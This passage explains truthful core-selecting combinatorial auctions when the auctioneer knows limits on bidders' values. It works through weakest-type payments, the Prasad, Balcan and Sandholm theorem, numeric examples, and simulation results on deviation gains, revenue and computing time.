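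Suppose the auctioneer in the two-item example knows that bidders 2 and 3 each value an item at 6 or more. If bidder 2's value were only 6, the best allocation would be worth 6 + 10 = 16. Bidder 3 values its item at 10, so bidder 2 pays 16 − 10 = 6, and bidder 3 pays the same. The total of 12 exceeds bidder 1's offer of 10, so the payments are in the core and bidding remains truthful. If the known minimum were 4, each would pay 14 − 10 = 4, and the total of 8 would be too low for the core.

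### When a truthful core-selecting auction exists

The theorem of Prasad and colleagues has three cases. If the weakest-type payments lie outside the core, no efficient DSIC auction has core payments. If they lie in the core, either they are the only such payments or there are infinitely many others. The first case holds because every core outcome then makes at least one bidder pay more than its weakest-type payment, which no truthful auction can do.

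Changing the floor in the example produces all three cases. The last column gives the smallest sum of deviation gains that a core-selecting auction can achieve.

| Floor for bidders 2 and 3 | Weakest-type payments | Total | Truthful core payments | Smallest sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0 | None | 10 |
| 4 | 4, 4 | 8 | None | 2 |
| 5 | 5, 5 | 10 | Only these | 0 |
| 6 | 6, 6 | 12 | Infinitely many | 0 |

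With a floor of 6, the auctioneer could also charge 5.5 each, or 6 and 4, by replacing Wₙ with a weighted average of Aₙ and Wₙ.

The theorem applies to only one set of values at a time. If the floor stays at 6 and bidder 1 values the pair at 14 instead of 10, bidders 2 and 3 still win and pay 6 each, but their total of 12 is now below bidder 1's offer. The same happens whenever bidder 1's value is between 12 and 20, so an auctioneer who wants core payments every time has to know something about bidder 1 as well.

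Suppose the auctioneer has an upper and a lower limit for each bidder's value but knows no value exactly. In this example, the weakest-type payments are then in the core for all allowed values only if the limits already determine who should win. If bidder 1's value cannot exceed 12, for instance, payments of 6 each from bidders 2 and 3 are always in the core, but the auctioneer could have sold them the items at those prices without an auction.

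Limits that link one bidder's value to another's are more useful, and the theorem allows them. Suppose the auctioneer knows only that the values of bidders 2 and 3 differ by at most 2. If bidder 3 bids 10, bidder 2's value must be at least 8, so bidder 2 pays 8. Bidder 3 also pays 8 by the same reasoning. Their total payment of 16 is in the core as long as bidder 1's value is at most 16. Similarly, in Ausubel and Baranov's analysis, truthful bidding was an equilibrium of the proxy auction when the local bidders' values were identical.

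### The smallest gains the limits allow

When the weakest-type payments are outside the core, Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm choose the core payments with the smallest total among those that charge no bidder less than its weakest-type payment. The proof that this minimises the sum of deviation gains follows Day and Raghavan's, with weakest-type payments in the place of VCG payments:

deviation gain of n = payment of n − weakest-type payment of n

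With a floor of 4, the new rule charges bidders 2 and 3 a total of 10, and the version that stays nearest to the weakest-type payments charges them 5 each. The Vickrey-nearest rule charges the same amounts, but it lets bidder 2 save almost 5 by misreporting. Under the new rule, bidder 2 can never pay less than 4, so it can save at most 1. The new rule reduces the sum of the gains from misreporting from 10 to 2.

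Their example adds two offers to Day and Raghavan's three-item auction, 23 for B and C together and 41 for all three items. Bidders 1, 2 and 3 still win with bids of 20 each and have VCG payments of 10 each. The auctioneer knows that bidder 2's value is at least 17 and bidder 3's is at least 15, so the weakest-type payments are 10, 17 and 15.

| Rule | Payments by bidders 1, 2, 3 | Total | Sum of deviation gains |
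|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-nearest | 14, 14, 13 | 41 | 11 |
| Nearest to weakest-type payments | 11, 17, 15 | 43 | 1 |

A floor also deals with the most extreme mismatch between small gains and large losses. In the earlier case where bidder 1 valued the pair at only 1, a floor of 4 puts payments of 4 and 4 in the core, and nobody has a reason to misreport.

The mismatch reappears when bidder 1's value is just above the sum of the floors. If it is 8.01, the deviation gains sum to 0.01. But if bidders 2 and 3 both bid 4 to get those gains, bidder 1 wins and the lost value is 11.99. So even with known limits, no fixed multiple of the deviation gains bounds the lost value.

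### Tests on simulated auctions

Prasad and colleagues tested the rule on 600 auctions from a standard generator, with 64 or 128 items and 250, 500 or 1,000 bids. They gave the auctioneer 1 to 16 random limits on each bidder's values. Each limit was a minimum for a weighted sum of the bidder's values for some packages, set at 50% to 100% of the true sum.

The sum of deviation gains fell steadily as the number of limits grew. In Prasad and colleagues' chart, the sums under the new and ordinary minimum-revenue rules range from roughly 250 to 500, and the efficient allocations were worth nearly 4,000. The limits therefore cut the gains by about half at most. With up to eight limits per bidder, the seller earned little more than under the ordinary rule. With 16, revenue under the new rule closed almost half the gap between the smallest core revenue and the total value.

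Exact truthfulness with core payments remained rare. In 2.0% of auctions with one limit per bidder, and 4.2% with 16, the weakest-type payments were in the core but the VCG payments were not. Limits helped the seller more clearly in another 7.5% of auctions, where the winners faced no effective competition, so VCG payments of zero were in the core and the ordinary core-selecting rules also collected nothing.

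To assess fairness, they measured how much of the payments above the weakest-type or VCG level fell on the lower-bidding half of the winners, and found similar results for the new and existing rules. This comparison groups winners by the size of their bids, so it does not capture unequal treatment of equal bids. In the three-item example, all three winners bid 20 but pay 11, 17 and 15 because the auctioneer knows more about two of them. A regulator might find that hard to defend. No rule of this kind can guarantee that the extra payments will be proportional to the bids, because a bidder whose value the auctioneer knows exactly already pays that full value, and the others must cover any shortfall.

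Finding the weakest types takes most of the additional computing time. The program finds them by constraint generation, as it does core payments, but each new constraint comes from the best allocation at the weakest values guessed so far. The table gives times for auctions with 250 or 500 bids and eight limits per bidder. The typical time is the geometric mean.

| Step | Typical time, seconds | Worst time, seconds |
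|---|---|---|
| VCG payments | 2.7 | 609 |
| Weakest-type payments | 10 to 15 | 1,515 to 1,896 |
| Core payments, Vickrey-nearest rule | 1.7 | 524 |
| Core payments, new rule | 1.0 | 475 |

When the tests included auctions with 1,000 bids, the slowest weakest-type calculation took over 13 hours, while the slowest VCG calculation took more than five. Calculations that long would be tolerable for a spectrum sale but too slow for selling an advertising slot.

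The tests treated the submitted bids as true values, so they could not measure any effect on efficiency. Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm list an equilibrium analysis of the new rules as future work, along with more realistic models of what auctioneers know.

### If the limits are wrong

The simulated limits on bidders' values were always correct because the program built them from the bids. A real auctioneer's limits can be wrong, and Prasad and colleagues leave open how to design the auction when the limits contain small errors.

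In the two-item example, suppose the auctioneer assumes a floor of 6, but bidder 2 values an item at only 5. If the auctioneer enforces the floor, bidder 2 does better to stay out, and the items produce a value of 10 instead of 15. The auctioneer could avoid this by never charging more than the bid, but then a bidder with a value of 10 could bid 1, win and pay 1. The rule is therefore truthful only if the auctioneer enforces the floor, which reduces efficiency when the floor is too high.

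A floor that is too low does much less harm. If the auctioneer assumes a minimum of 4 when the true minimum is 6, the weakest-type auction is still truthful and efficient, but it collects less revenue and its payments may fall outside the core. An auctioneer in doubt should therefore choose cautious limits, although these also remove less of the deviation gain.

If the auctioneer infers the limits on a bidder's values from its behaviour in earlier auctions, a low bid now lowers the floor on its values in later ones. Truthful bidding may then be a dominant strategy in each auction taken alone, but not for a company that expects to take part in the next one.
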